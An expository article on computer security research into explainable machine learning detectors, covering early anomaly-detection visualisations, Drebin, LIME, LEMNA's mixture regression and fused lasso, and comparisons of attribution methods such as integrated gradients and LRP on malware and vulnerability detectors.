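# What the Computer Security Community Contributed to Machine Learning Interpretability

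## Why security researchers wanted detectors that explain themselves

Machine learning interpretability is the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs and of methods for inspecting that process. Most of its best-known work comes from machine learning conferences and AI laboratories. Computer security researchers, who publish mainly at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS, built up their own body of work for a practical reason. They used machine learning to build detectors, which are models that flag files, apps, code or network traffic as malicious, vulnerable or abnormal. Relying on a detector that nobody can inspect is risky because someone, usually an analyst with a long queue and little time, has to act on what it flags, and because attackers are trying to evade it.

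The first attempts to make detectors explain themselves, in the mid-2000s, only highlighted the suspicious parts of a web request in colour. Security researchers later checked whether explanations were right, used them to repair detectors, audited systems from outside, searched models for planted behaviour, and attacked the explanations themselves.

### What a learned detector does

A conventional detector compares its input with signatures, which are patterns that a person wrote after studying a known attack. A learned detector gets its decision rule from examples. Its builders turn each example into a list of numbers and fit a model to the lists. The model scores each new input, and a score above a threshold raises an alarm.

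In malware classification, a model separates malicious programs from harmless ones using evidence such as the system functions a program calls or the servers it contacts. Binary analysis tries to recover the variable names, data types and function boundaries that a compiler discards when it turns a program into machine instructions. A model might predict, byte by byte, where each function begins. This is not itself detection, but analysts rely on the result when they take apart a suspicious program, so the model's mistakes can carry over into their analysis. Intrusion detection watches a running system or network for attacks. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer et al., 2022) traces it to an early admission by security researchers that nobody can provably protect a whole infrastructure, so attacks have to be detected as they happen.

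Much of the early history concerns anomaly detection, a kind of intrusion detection in which a system learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything far from it. Its appeal is that it can catch a new attack sooner than signatures can. Someone has to find and study an attack before writing a signature to match it, and by then a worm may have spread.

A feature is a measurable property of a model's input, such as how often a certain string occurs in a packet. Feature attribution explains an output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. White-box access to a model includes its weights and internal values, while black-box access allows only sending inputs and reading outputs. A threat model describes who the adversary is, what they want, what they know and what they can change.

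The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are used in different ways. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning for security, calls a decision tree white-box and a neural network black-box, regardless of who has access to the weights. In the older security papers, "black box" means opaque.

### The first explanations

In *Combining a Bayesian Classifier with Visualisation*, Axelsson (2004) applied a simple statistical classifier to a web server's log and added a display of how it reached its verdicts. The operator could see when the classifier was right or wrong and retrain it immediately.

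A year later Laskov, Rieck and colleagues (2005), in *Visualization of anomaly detection using prediction sensitivity*, wrote that transparency is essential for any intrusion detector used in practice. Their detector scored each network connection by its distance from the centre of the data. To explain a score s(x), they took its derivative with respect to each feature, ∂s(x)/∂xₖ, which measures how much the score changes when that feature rises slightly. Image-recognition researchers later popularized the same derivative as the saliency map. Laskov and colleagues compared the features picked out by the derivatives with the rules that RIPPER, a standard rule-learning program, produced from the same data.

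For the "ping of death", an attack that crashes a machine with one oversized packet, the derivatives pointed to the number of bytes sent and to malformed packet fragments, both of which belong to the attack. RIPPER produced a rule that flagged any connection sending at least 564 bytes. Rules are supposed to be the readable option, and anyone can read this one, but nothing about the attack makes 564 the dividing line. For another attack, which gives a local user administrator rights, both methods picked irrelevant features because the data held none that clearly reflected the attack, a problem no explanation method could have fixed.

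*Visualization and Explanation of Payload-Based Anomaly Detection* (Rieck and Laskov, 2009) is the fullest early treatment. It starts from an operator's need to know, after an alarm, why the detector flagged a payload (the content that a connection carries) and which part of the payload was responsible. Rieck and Laskov treated each payload as a string and counted its overlapping substrings of a fixed length. For example, with substrings of length two and an alphabet of "a" and "b", the payload "aabaab" becomes the vector (2, 2, 1, 0), because it contains "aa" twice, "ab" twice, "ba" once and "bb" never. Real payloads draw on 256 byte values, so with substrings of length three the vector has nearly 17 million entries, almost all of them zero.

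Normality is then a point in the same space. Rieck and Laskov averaged the vectors of 2,500 randomly drawn connections to get a reference vector θ, and scored a new payload z by its distance from that point:

A(z) = ‖φ(z) − θ‖ = √ Σₛ (φₛ(z) − θₛ)²

Here φₛ(z) is the frequency of substring s in the payload. Each term under the root belongs to one substring, so a plot of the terms, which Rieck and Laskov called feature differences, shows which substrings made the payload differ from normal. The terms add up exactly to the square of the score, so the explanation involves no approximation, which is true of few explanations of later, more complicated models. The plots leave out substrings that normal traffic contains and the payload lacks, so if a missing substring caused an alarm, the operator would not see it.

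They tried the method on three real attacks. The first overflowed a memory buffer in a file-transfer server, and the plot peaked at "AAA" and "111", the padding that filled the buffer. The second injected commands into a web server, and the peaks included "%20", "%3b" and "%26", the web encodings of a space, a semicolon and an ampersand, which anyone who knows the Unix command line will recognize as signs of the attack. In the third, most of the malicious code was disguised and stayed unreadable, but the plot still peaked at punctuation typical of the programming language PHP and at fragments of the vulnerable software's name.

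Rieck and Laskov reasoned that an operator might not trust a list of extracted strings and would want to see the payload itself. Their second technique, feature shading, prints the whole payload and darkens the suspicious bytes. Each position gets the average of −θₛ² over the substrings that cover it. Values near zero print dark, because they mean that normal traffic hardly ever contains those substrings. In the file-transfer attack, the login commands print pale and the overflow prints dark. Shading follows the anomaly score less closely than the difference plot does, because its formula uses only θ. A common string repeated a thousand times would raise the score but still print pale.

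No operator took part in this work. The evidence that the pictures help is that Rieck and Laskov could recognise the attacks in them, but they already knew which attacks they had chosen.

### The semantic gap

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why almost nobody ran anomaly detectors on real networks, even though researchers had been publishing on them for more than twenty years. Both worked on Bro, a network monitor now called Zeek, and understood the work of network operators.

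Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks machine learning does well. A program that reads handwriting sorts inputs into classes it has seen many examples of, whereas an anomaly detector has many examples of normal traffic and has to recognise anything that doesn't fit. Its errors also do more harm. A bad book recommendation does a shop little damage, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be ruinous. Because attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. Traffic also varies so much, even within one network, that "normal" is hard to define, and there was hardly any good public data for testing. Sommer and Paxson also wanted researchers to specify their threat model before building anything.

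The item on their list that matters most for interpretability is what they called the semantic gap. An anomaly detector flags activity that differs from its training data, but the operator needs to know whether the activity is an attack and what to do about it. The operator can't work this out from a score alone, partly because the answer depends on local rules. Heavy file sharing, for example, may violate policy at a bank but be normal at a university.

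Sommer and Paxson's main recommendation, addressed more to researchers than to operators, was to "understand what the system is doing." Someone who proposes a detector should be able to explain why it catches what it does and misses the rest. They should examine its successes as well as its failures, since a model can be right for reasons its builder never intended. Sommer and Paxson thought that another good detection rate on an old dataset taught the field very little. Their paper is on IEEE's 2020 list of Test of Time awards.

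An attribution can show an operator which features raised an alarm, but the operator needs other knowledge to judge whether the alarm is right. The peaks in Rieck and Laskov's plots show which strings are unusual, but the operator has to recognise that they spell out a shell command and that a shell command does not belong in a web request. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. One manager described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft. An attribution method could have correctly pointed to the size, the encryption and the hour, and the alarm would still have been false. Recognising the mistake required a fact about the organisation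 that the model did not have.

### Rieck's five factors

Rieck (2011), in *Computer Security and Machine Learning*, extended Sommer and Paxson's analysis from network intrusion detection to security in general. He named five factors that determine whether a learning method is useful for security. Effectivity means the method finds threats with a tolerable number of false alarms, and efficiency means it does so fast enough to beat conventional tools. Most research had addressed only these two. Rieck added transparency, meaning the system can explain its decisions; controllability, meaning an operator can immediately correct a wrong decision and adapt the system; and robustness against an adversary who tampers with the training or tries to evade detection.

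Rieck suggested translating statistical models back into string patterns and rules, because an operator can edit a rule but cannot sensibly edit a vector. The translation is meant to let operators control a detector as well as understand it.

Sommer and Paxson had suggested confining machine learning to the preprocessing of data. Rieck disagreed, arguing that learning protects against new attacks only if it is in the first line of defence. An opaque model does limited harm in the background if people still write the final rules, but when the model is in the first line of defence, the operator has to accept its decisions.

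Rieck's best-known claim is that no practitioner is willing to operate a black-box system that fails to explain its decisions. Rieck cited no survey for this, and taken literally it turned out to be false. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners, 14 of whom had used or designed machine learning tools for classifying security events. They complained about opacity, and one manager compared the output to a "check engine light", but they stopped using a tool because of false positives. Hand-written rules were not always clearer, and the same manager described tracking down whoever had written a signature to ask what it meant. According to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of security operations centres now use AI or machine learning tools, though only 36% have built them into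 a defined workflow. The 79% figure covers tools of every kind, so it doesn't show how many explain their decisions. Still, one engineer told Thurner and colleagues that they used language models every day without fully understanding them, and many of the 25 participants named the lack of explanations as a key problem but were pushed by competitive pressure to adopt the models anyway.

So practitioners do use black-box detectors, though they dislike doing so. This claim is weaker than Rieck's, but it is enough to motivate research on detectors that explain themselves.

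### Who gets the explanation

Security researchers mostly wanted explanations for people other than those a model judges. Public debate about explainable AI tends to focus on the people judged, such as a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned them down and may have a legal right to a reason. Nadeem and colleagues find that the security literature describes three groups who use explanations. These are the analysts and other users who work with a model's output, the designers who build the model, and adversaries, which is the only group that includes the author of a flagged program.

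A good explanation for a defender can be technical, such as a plot of three-byte substrings that would be no use to a loan applicant. It has to lead to the right action, often within minutes, and it matters little whether the person affected would accept it as fair. The defender may have good reason to keep it secret, because telling attackers which strings gave them away helps them with the next attempt.

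The separation isn't complete. Nadeem and colleagues also mention European rules on a right to explanation, and courts that will not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify its relevance to the case. A developer is also an affected person when a detector blocks their harmless app, though the early papers say little about such people.

The boundaries of the security community are less clear than a list of four conferences suggests. When Rieck and Laskov published their visualisations, Rieck worked in the Machine Learning Group of the Berlin Institute of Technology. Klaus-Robert Müller, a prominent machine learning researcher, co-authored the 2005 paper and was an examiner of Rieck's dissertation, *Machine Learning for Application-Layer Intrusion Detection* (2009). Feature shading was inspired by a method for finding patterns in DNA. Nadeem and colleagues found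 the later literature scattered across machine learning, security, graphics and software engineering.

Sorting papers by venue is a workable convention, but it does not settle who had an idea first. Under this convention, Drebin, an Android malware detector that lists the reasons for its detections, counts as security work because it appeared at NDSS. LEMNA, a method for explaining neural networks in security tasks, also counts because it appeared at CCS.

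## Explaining one verdict on a program or file

*Drebin* can list the reasons for a detection because its score is a plain sum. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed it to check Android apps on the phone itself. Without running the app, it reads the disassembled code and the manifest, a file in every Android app that lists what the app needs, and collects eight sets of text strings. Four sets come from the manifest: requested hardware, requested permissions, component names, and the system messages the app is set to receive. The other four come from the code: calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions those calls use, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses.

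The apps in the study contained about 545,000 different strings. Each app becomes a vector with a 1 for every string it contains and a 0 for every other. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, then learns one weight wₛ for each string s. The score of an app x is the sum of the weights of its strings:

f(x) = Σ wₛ, over all strings s in x

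Drebin classifies an app as malware if its score is above a threshold. It explains a detection by taking the largest weights in the sum that produced the score and inserting the string for each into a template sentence, such as "App uses hardware feature camera." Like Rieck and Laskov's difference plots, the explanation involves no approximation.

Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, counting an app as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. Drebin caught 94% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and only one of the ten scanners caught more. They also averaged Drebin's explanations within each malware family. FakeInstaller secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and its five largest weights belong to the call sendSMS (1.12), the permission SEND_SMS (0.84), telephony hardware (0.57), the call sendTextMessage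 (0.52) and permission to read the phone's state (0.50). For GoldDream, which steals data, the name of the server that receives the data has the second-largest weight.

These lists make sense, but four of FakeInstaller's five strings reflect one ability, sending texts. The telephony entry appears in the manifest automatically when an app requests permission to use text messages. The learning algorithm had to split the weight among strings that usually occur together, and a different split could have given almost the same scores. So the total is exact, but an individual weight is a less reliable guide to its string's importance than it seems. The list also leaves out the strings that counted in the app's favour. Many of Drebin's false alarms were harmless apps that send texts and read sensitive data and contain little else. Arp and colleagues suggested that the explanation would help a user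 decide whether such an app needs those functions, but none of their experiments involved users.

### From weights to a fitted line

A neural network that takes the same strings as input has no single weight for each one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt a version of Drebin with two hidden layers of 200 units. Each string feeds into the first layer through 200 weights, and each unit applies a nonlinear function before passing its result on. A string's contribution therefore depends on which other strings the app contains. Permission to send texts might raise the score a lot in a wallpaper app and hardly at all in a messaging app, so no fixed list of weights can explain the verdict.

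The best-known way round this comes from mainstream interpretability. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and reading the linear model's weights. The linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to another model's answers and studied in its place. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs only black-box access.

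LIME first describes the input x as a list of parts that are present, such as the words of a text. It then makes many altered copies by removing random subsets of the parts, and asks the model for its output on each copy. Copies close to the original get more weight, according to π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally it looks for the linear model g that minimises

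Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output on a copy and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy kept. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only a fixed number of nonzero weights, say ten.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers also acknowledged that if a model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that matches it. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the output on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

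### Two assumptions that security data break

In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued that this limit usually applies in security. A linear fit near the input works only if the boundary between the two classes is nearly straight there. For a complex network, they wrote, the straight stretch can be so small that many of the altered copies fall outside it, and the fitted line then describes a different region from the one being explained.

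Their other objection was that LIME gives each feature its own coefficient, as if the features' effects did not depend on one another. In machine code, the meaning of a byte depends heavily on the bytes around it, since one instruction can span several bytes. Security researchers often used recurrent networks for code. These networks read a sequence in order and carry information from one position to the next, so a verdict can depend on bytes occurring together.

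Guo and colleagues also thought that errors in an explanation matter more for programs and files than in image recognition. A viewer can still understand an explanation of a photograph that gets the edges of an object slightly wrong, but one wrongly highlighted byte can lead an analyst to the wrong instruction.

They wanted to keep black-box access because analysts often use models that someone else trained, without access to the weights or training data. They also believed that no existing explanation method worked well on recurrent networks. This was too pessimistic, since Warnecke and colleagues later applied several methods based on gradients, the kind of derivative Laskov had used in 2005, to a recurrent network that finds vulnerabilities.

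### How LEMNA works

LEMNA begins, like LIME, by blanking out random subsets of one input's features and recording the network's output on each altered copy. Guo and colleagues used 500 copies for each explanation.

In place of a single line, it fits a mixture of K linear regressions:

y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ)

Each component k has its own coefficients βₖ, a noise term εₖ and a weight πₖ, the component's share of the samples. Guo and colleagues used six components (K = 6).

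They fitted the mixture by expectation maximisation, a standard procedure for circular problems like this one, where fitting the lines requires knowing which samples belong to each line, and that in turn depends on where the lines are. The procedure starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates how likely it is that each line produced each sample, given how far the sample is from the line and how many samples the line already has. The maximisation step refits every line to the samples assigned to it and updates the weights and noise levels. The loop ends when the assignments stop changing.

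Whenever LEMNA refits a line, it also enforces a limit on how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ:

Σⱼ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S

This limit comes from the fused lasso, which Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso* for features that have a natural order. It pushes neighbouring bytes towards the same coefficient, so LEMNA picks out bytes in groups. Guo and colleagues illustrated the idea with a review of a vacuum cleaner, where the phrase "not worth the price" usefully explains a negative verdict, while the word "not" alone would be misleading.

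Finally, LEMNA selects the component that best matches the network near the input, ranks the features by that component's coefficients, and presents the top few as the explanation.

In their worked example, the network looks for function starts in machine code, and the input includes these seven bytes, written in hexadecimal:

90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c

For each byte, the network outputs the probability that a function begins there. It gives 0.99 for the byte 83 and 0.01 for each of the others. The last three bytes are one instruction, which reserves working memory for a function. The byte 90 is an instruction that does nothing, and compilers insert runs of it as padding so the next function begins at a convenient address. LEMNA ranked the 90 before the function start as the most important reason for the verdict, and an experienced analyst could well have given the same reason.

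LEMNA's mixture model is less flexible than the description suggests. An average of linear functions with fixed weights is itself linear, since Σₖ πₖ(βₖ · x) equals (Σₖ πₖβₖ) · x, so the mixture formula can't follow a curved boundary by itself. The model helps by sorting the copies. Those on which the network behaves differently can go to other components, where they no longer distort the line that LEMNA ends up using. The explanation is still one linear model, as in LIME.

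Giving two features equal coefficients also does not capture dependence between them. Suppose a network outputs 1 when bytes a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit to the four possible cases is 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25, which predicts 0.25 when only one byte is present, instead of 0, and 0.75 when both are, instead of 1. The two coefficients are already equal, so the fused lasso, which pushes coefficients together, changes nothing. To express "only when both occur", a model needs a term that multiplies a by b, and LEMNA has none. The fused lasso may still help an analyst by presenting whole instructions, but LEMNA still assumes that features act independently.

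### Testing whether the highlighted features matter

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two kinds of classifier. To detect function starts, they compiled a standard collection of 2,200 binaries at four optimisation levels, from O0 (none) to O3 (the most), and trained a recurrent network for each level on sequences of up to 200 bytes. To detect malware, they trained a simpler network on 4,999 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files, using 135 hand-designed features, such as whether the file contains JavaScript. All five networks had precision and recall above 98%. LEMNA took about ten seconds to produce each explanation.

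They first measured how closely each surrogate reproduced the network's output, using the root mean square error:

| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 |

The gap is large, but this measure is weak evidence for the explanations. It compares the two outputs only at the test input, so a surrogate that repeated the network's answer would have zero error without ranking any features. LEMNA is also so flexible that a close match is unsurprising. For the PDF classifier, it fits 810 coefficients, 135 for each of six components, to 500 samples.

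Three further tests more directly assess fidelity, or how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Each test uses an explanation to alter the input, then checks whether the network still gives the original label.

- The deduction test blanks the top-ranked features. If they were the real reasons, the label should change.
- The augmentation test copies the top-ranked features into a random input of the opposite class. If they are enough to cause the verdict, that input should take on the original label.
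- The synthetic test keeps the top-ranked features and fills in everything else at random. The label should survive.

LEMNA did well on all three tests. When Guo and colleagues blanked the top 5 of 200 bytes, the function-start networks kept the original label in at most 25% of cases, and after the top 35 the figure was close to zero. With 25 bytes on unoptimised code, the networks gave the original label in 5.8% of deduction tests, 93.9% of augmentation tests and 98.0% of synthetic tests. For PDF files, copying five features into a file of the opposite class changed its label 75% of the time. LIME did worse throughout, and on the PDF classifier it was no better than choosing features at random. Guo and colleagues attributed the PDF result to the sparse features, which make the decision boundary jagged. They also tried SHAP, a relative of LIME that uses Shapley values from game theory, and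 found it slow and less accurate than LIME.

For function starts, though, the comparison methods were easy to beat. Most of the evidence that a function begins at a certain byte lies within a few bytes of it, while the random baseline chose from all 200. Simply blanking the start byte and its four nearest neighbours requires no explanation method and might well change the label almost as often. Guo and colleagues did not report such a comparison. The PDF result is harder to dismiss, because those features have no positions for a simple rule to use.

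### The rules LEMNA recovered

Guo and colleagues also read the explanations to see what the function-start networks had learned. The explanations matched several signs of a function start that specialists already know. In unoptimised code, 95% of functions begin with the bytes 55 89 e5, which save the caller's position in memory and set up a new one. LEMNA highlighted this pattern for one such function. At level O1 it highlighted c3, the instruction that returns from a function, just before the start of the next function. At O2 and O3 it highlighted the padding that compilers insert between functions.

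The known signs cover only about 30% of functions at the two highest optimisation levels, because optimisation makes code more varied. Yet the networks still found more than 98% of function starts at those levels, so they must have learned other signs too. The explanations revealed some of these. For example, the routine that starts a program always begins with 31 ed 5e. LEMNA highlighted ed and 5e and gave 31 less importance, which makes sense because 31 is common in the middle of functions. In another case it highlighted the byte 04, the offset in an instruction that loads a value from memory. That offset makes the instruction fetch the function's first argument, which functions often do at the beginning. A different offset would be much weaker evidence of a function start.

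A reverse engineer could use such rules without the network. Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to diagnose the networks' errors and retrain them. But they chose the published cases by hand, after grouping identical explanations, and did not report how many explanations matched no sensible rule. If the fused lasso pushes neighbouring bytes towards equal scores, the method may also highlight a whole instruction even where the network relied on one byte of it.

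### What the fused-lasso limit leaves to rank

There is a more basic difficulty with the limit S. The difference between any two coefficients can't exceed the sum of the steps between them, so for any positions i < j:

|βⱼ − βᵢ| ≤ |βᵢ₊₁ − βᵢ| + … + |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S

All the coefficients therefore lie within S of each other, however far apart the features are. Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001 for function starts. Suppose that blanking one byte lowers the network's output from 0.99 to 0.01. To reproduce this, a linear model must give that byte a coefficient almost 1 higher than the coefficients of bytes with no effect. The limit allows a difference of at most 0.0001. Even if the regression used raw byte values, which go up to 255, that difference could change the output by less than 0.03.

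A very small S is also likely to remove most of the ranking, even though tiny differences between coefficients are enough to rank them. For one byte in the middle of a sequence to stand out, the coefficients have to step up and then down again, so the byte can rise by at most half of S. When S is very small, the fit usually does best by using all of S on a single step, at the position where it reduces the error most. The sequence then splits into two blocks, and every byte within a block gets the same score. The explanations that Guo and colleagues published instead use four levels of highlighting and often pick out single bytes.

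The fidelity tests make it hard to believe that the rankings were meaningless, so the software may have done something other than what the paper describes. The code release, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, requires an R package called genlasso, which solves a closely related problem. Instead of capping the sum of differences, it adds a penalty equal to that sum multiplied by a number λ. A small λ means weak smoothing, whereas a small S means strong smoothing. If 0.0001 was used as λ, the coefficients were free to differ, which would explain the good results. This is a guess, and it conflicts with the paper, which states that a larger S relaxes the constraint and sets S to 10,000 for PDF files because their features are fairly independent.

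Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA with S at 0.001 for sequences, and their results look more like what the formula predicts. On the vulnerability finder, LEMNA gave high scores to a large share of the input, which they traced to the fused lasso. On one malicious Android app, it scored 2,048 features above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a method that passes scores back through the network's layers scored only 14 that high. Nearly equal coefficients would have this effect, because rescaling puts them all near the same end of the scale. The original fused lasso, by Tibshirani and colleagues, penalises the differences between coefficients and also their size, and the size penalty drives many of them to zero. LEMNA omits the size penalty, so it has no term that pushes an unimportant byte's coefficient towards zero. LEMNA ranked near the bottom of the six methods that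 Warnecke and colleagues compared.

A mixture of regressions may still be a good idea. On PDF files, a limit S of 10,000 is so loose that it has practically no effect, so LEMNA's advantage over LIME there has to come from the mixture. For code, the published results don't show which part helped. Guo and colleagues varied the number of samples, the number of components and S, and the test results moved by less than one percentage point. But the settings they printed have at least four components and an S of at most 0.001. Testing a single component or no limit would have been more informative.

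### Graphs and source code

The fused lasso assumes features that belong together sit next to each other. Programs often break this assumption, because a jump or a function call can connect instructions far apart in the file. Much recent work on malware therefore represents a program as a graph. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) surveys this approach. The graph's edges record, for example, which piece of code can run after which, or how calls to the operating system depend on one another. A graph neural network then builds a description of each node from its neighbours' descriptions.

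An explanation of a graph-based detector's verdict identifies the nodes, edges or subgraphs that most influenced it. In principle, this suits analysts better than a list of bytes, because a subgraph can show that a program reads a file, encrypts it and deletes the original, whereas a ranked list would contain the same three calls without showing how they are connected. The graph also includes the relations that LEMNA was designed to recover from the order of the bytes.

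Graphs can be so large that researchers remove nodes and edges before training, and an explanation can't point to anything they removed. Data is also scarce, because building a graph requires the original program and many public datasets contain only extracted features. Shokouhinejad and colleagues list one collection with almost ten million malicious Windows programs that anyone can download, but its harmless programs aren't publicly available. Researchers need harmless programs for comparison to tell whether a highlighted subgraph is typical of malware.

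For models that read source code, the unit of explanation is usually a token, such as a name, a number or a bracket. An analyst can easily read too much into such an explanation, even when it is correct. VulDeePecker, the vulnerability finder in the study by Warnecke and colleagues, replaces names and numbers with placeholders before passing code to its network. One of its test programs tries to copy 100 characters into a space for 50, and the explanation highlighted the placeholders INT0 and INT1. The network could not have compared the two sizes, because it never received the numbers 50 and 100. But an analyst with the source code open would naturally take INT0 and INT1 for those sizes and conclude that the network had detected the mismatch.

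## Checking whether an explanation is right and usable

Two explanation methods often give different reasons for the same verdict. For example, a VulDeePecker test program fills a 100-character string with wmemset, then overflows a 50-character buffer by copying the string into it with memmove. LIME attributed the network's verdict to memmove and counted wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability, while another method, integrated gradients, highlighted wmemset. An analyst would prefer LIME's explanation because it identifies the faulty line, but the network could have based its verdict on wmemset.

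Warnecke and colleagues measured how common such disagreements are. For each verdict, they took the k features that each method scored highest and calculated the overlap between every two methods:

IS(i, j) = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k

Here Tᵢ is the set of top features from method i. An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they share no features. The comparison used k = 10, since an expert might read about ten features, and k = 50 for a detector with very long inputs. The overlaps were low enough that an analyst can't simply swap one method for another, and on VulDeePecker every method gave a different top ten.

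"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" proposes six criteria for choosing between explanation methods. Descriptive accuracy and descriptive sparsity apply in any field. Completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness were added for security, where an attacker may submit inputs designed to mislead an explanation method or slow it down. The paper tests the methods on rebuilt versions of four published detectors.

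| Detector | Task | Network | Input | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Feedforward | Strings from the app | 129,013 | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | PDF malware | Feedforward | 135 features | 10,000 | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | Convolutional | Raw instructions, up to about 530,000 | 2,123 | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C and C++ code | Recurrent | 50 tokens | 39,757 | 90.8% |

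LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only black-box access. The other three methods use the network's weights. They are plain gradients (the derivative from Laskov's 2005 paper), integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Integrated gradients and LRP

A plain gradient measures how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly, so it fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose a detector checks an app for two suspicious strings and outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b are each 1 if the corresponding string is present and 0 if not. Either string is enough for a score of 1. If the app contains both, a + b is 2, and a slight change to a or b leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the two strings are the only reason for the alarm.

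Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a vector of zeros, and moving in a straight line to the real input x. It adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the distance the feature has moved:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, both strings have the value α after a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the app, and the output is min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each string gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs for the app and the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 steps, or 256 for VulDeePecker.

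LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. At each unit, it divides the score among the units in the layer below in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 0.9 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those two get 0.6 and 0.3. The total should stay the same in all L layers:

Σᵢ rᵢ¹ = Σᵢ rᵢ² = … = Σᵢ rᵢᴸ

The variant in the study adds a small constant to the divisor so that scores don't become extremely large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. This makes the totals only approximately equal.

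### Descriptive accuracy and sparsity

Nobody has a list of the features a network really used, so Warnecke and colleagues tested fidelity indirectly. They deleted the k features that an explanation ranked highest and recorded the network's new score for the class c it had originally chosen:

DAₖ(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0)_c

The test resembles LEMNA's deduction test, except that it records the score and not just whether the label stays the same. The better the explanation, the faster the score should fall as k grows. The area under the curve of average score against k summarises the result, and a smaller area is better. Deleting a feature meant setting it to zero in Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replacing an instruction with one that does nothing in DAMD, and replacing a token with a vector of zeros in VulDeePecker.

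An explanation that ranks features well can still be useless if it marks thousands of them as important. To measure sparsity, they scaled the scores to the range from −1 to 1, made a normalised histogram h of them, and calculated the share that lies within a distance t of zero:

MAZ(t) = ∫₋ₜᵗ h(s) ds, for t between 0 and 1

MAZ, or "mass around zero", is the share of features whose scores are within t of zero. If most features have scores near zero, MAZ rises steeply at small t and the area under its curve is close to 1. Because MAZ is a share, it is a poor guide to how much an analyst has to read. In DAMD's largest apps, one feature in a thousand is about 500 instructions.

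The table gives averages over the four detectors. The last column is the overlap between the top features from repeated runs on the same input.

| Method | Area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) | Area under the MAZ curve (higher is sparser) | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 |
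| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 |

Warnecke and colleagues concluded that methods with access to the weights rank higher on every criterion, which is too strong for accuracy because LIME did slightly better than plain gradients. Much of LIME's deficit against integrated gradients also comes from DAMD, where LIME scored 0.919 and integrated gradients 0.499. Without DAMD, the averages are 0.469 and 0.409, and on VulDeePecker LIME was slightly ahead. LIME had only 500 altered copies for each explanation, too few for a regression to separate the effects of hundreds of thousands of instructions. More copies might have narrowed the gap but would have taken more time.

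Two methods with good average scores can also disagree. Warnecke (2024), in *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, applied LRP to the program with the buffer overflow. LRP highlighted memmove, as LIME did, so its explanation of this prediction conflicted with that of the other method in the top two by average score.

### Completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness

A method is complete if it can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input. If the network gives every altered copy of an input the same label, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA have nothing to learn from. For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero.

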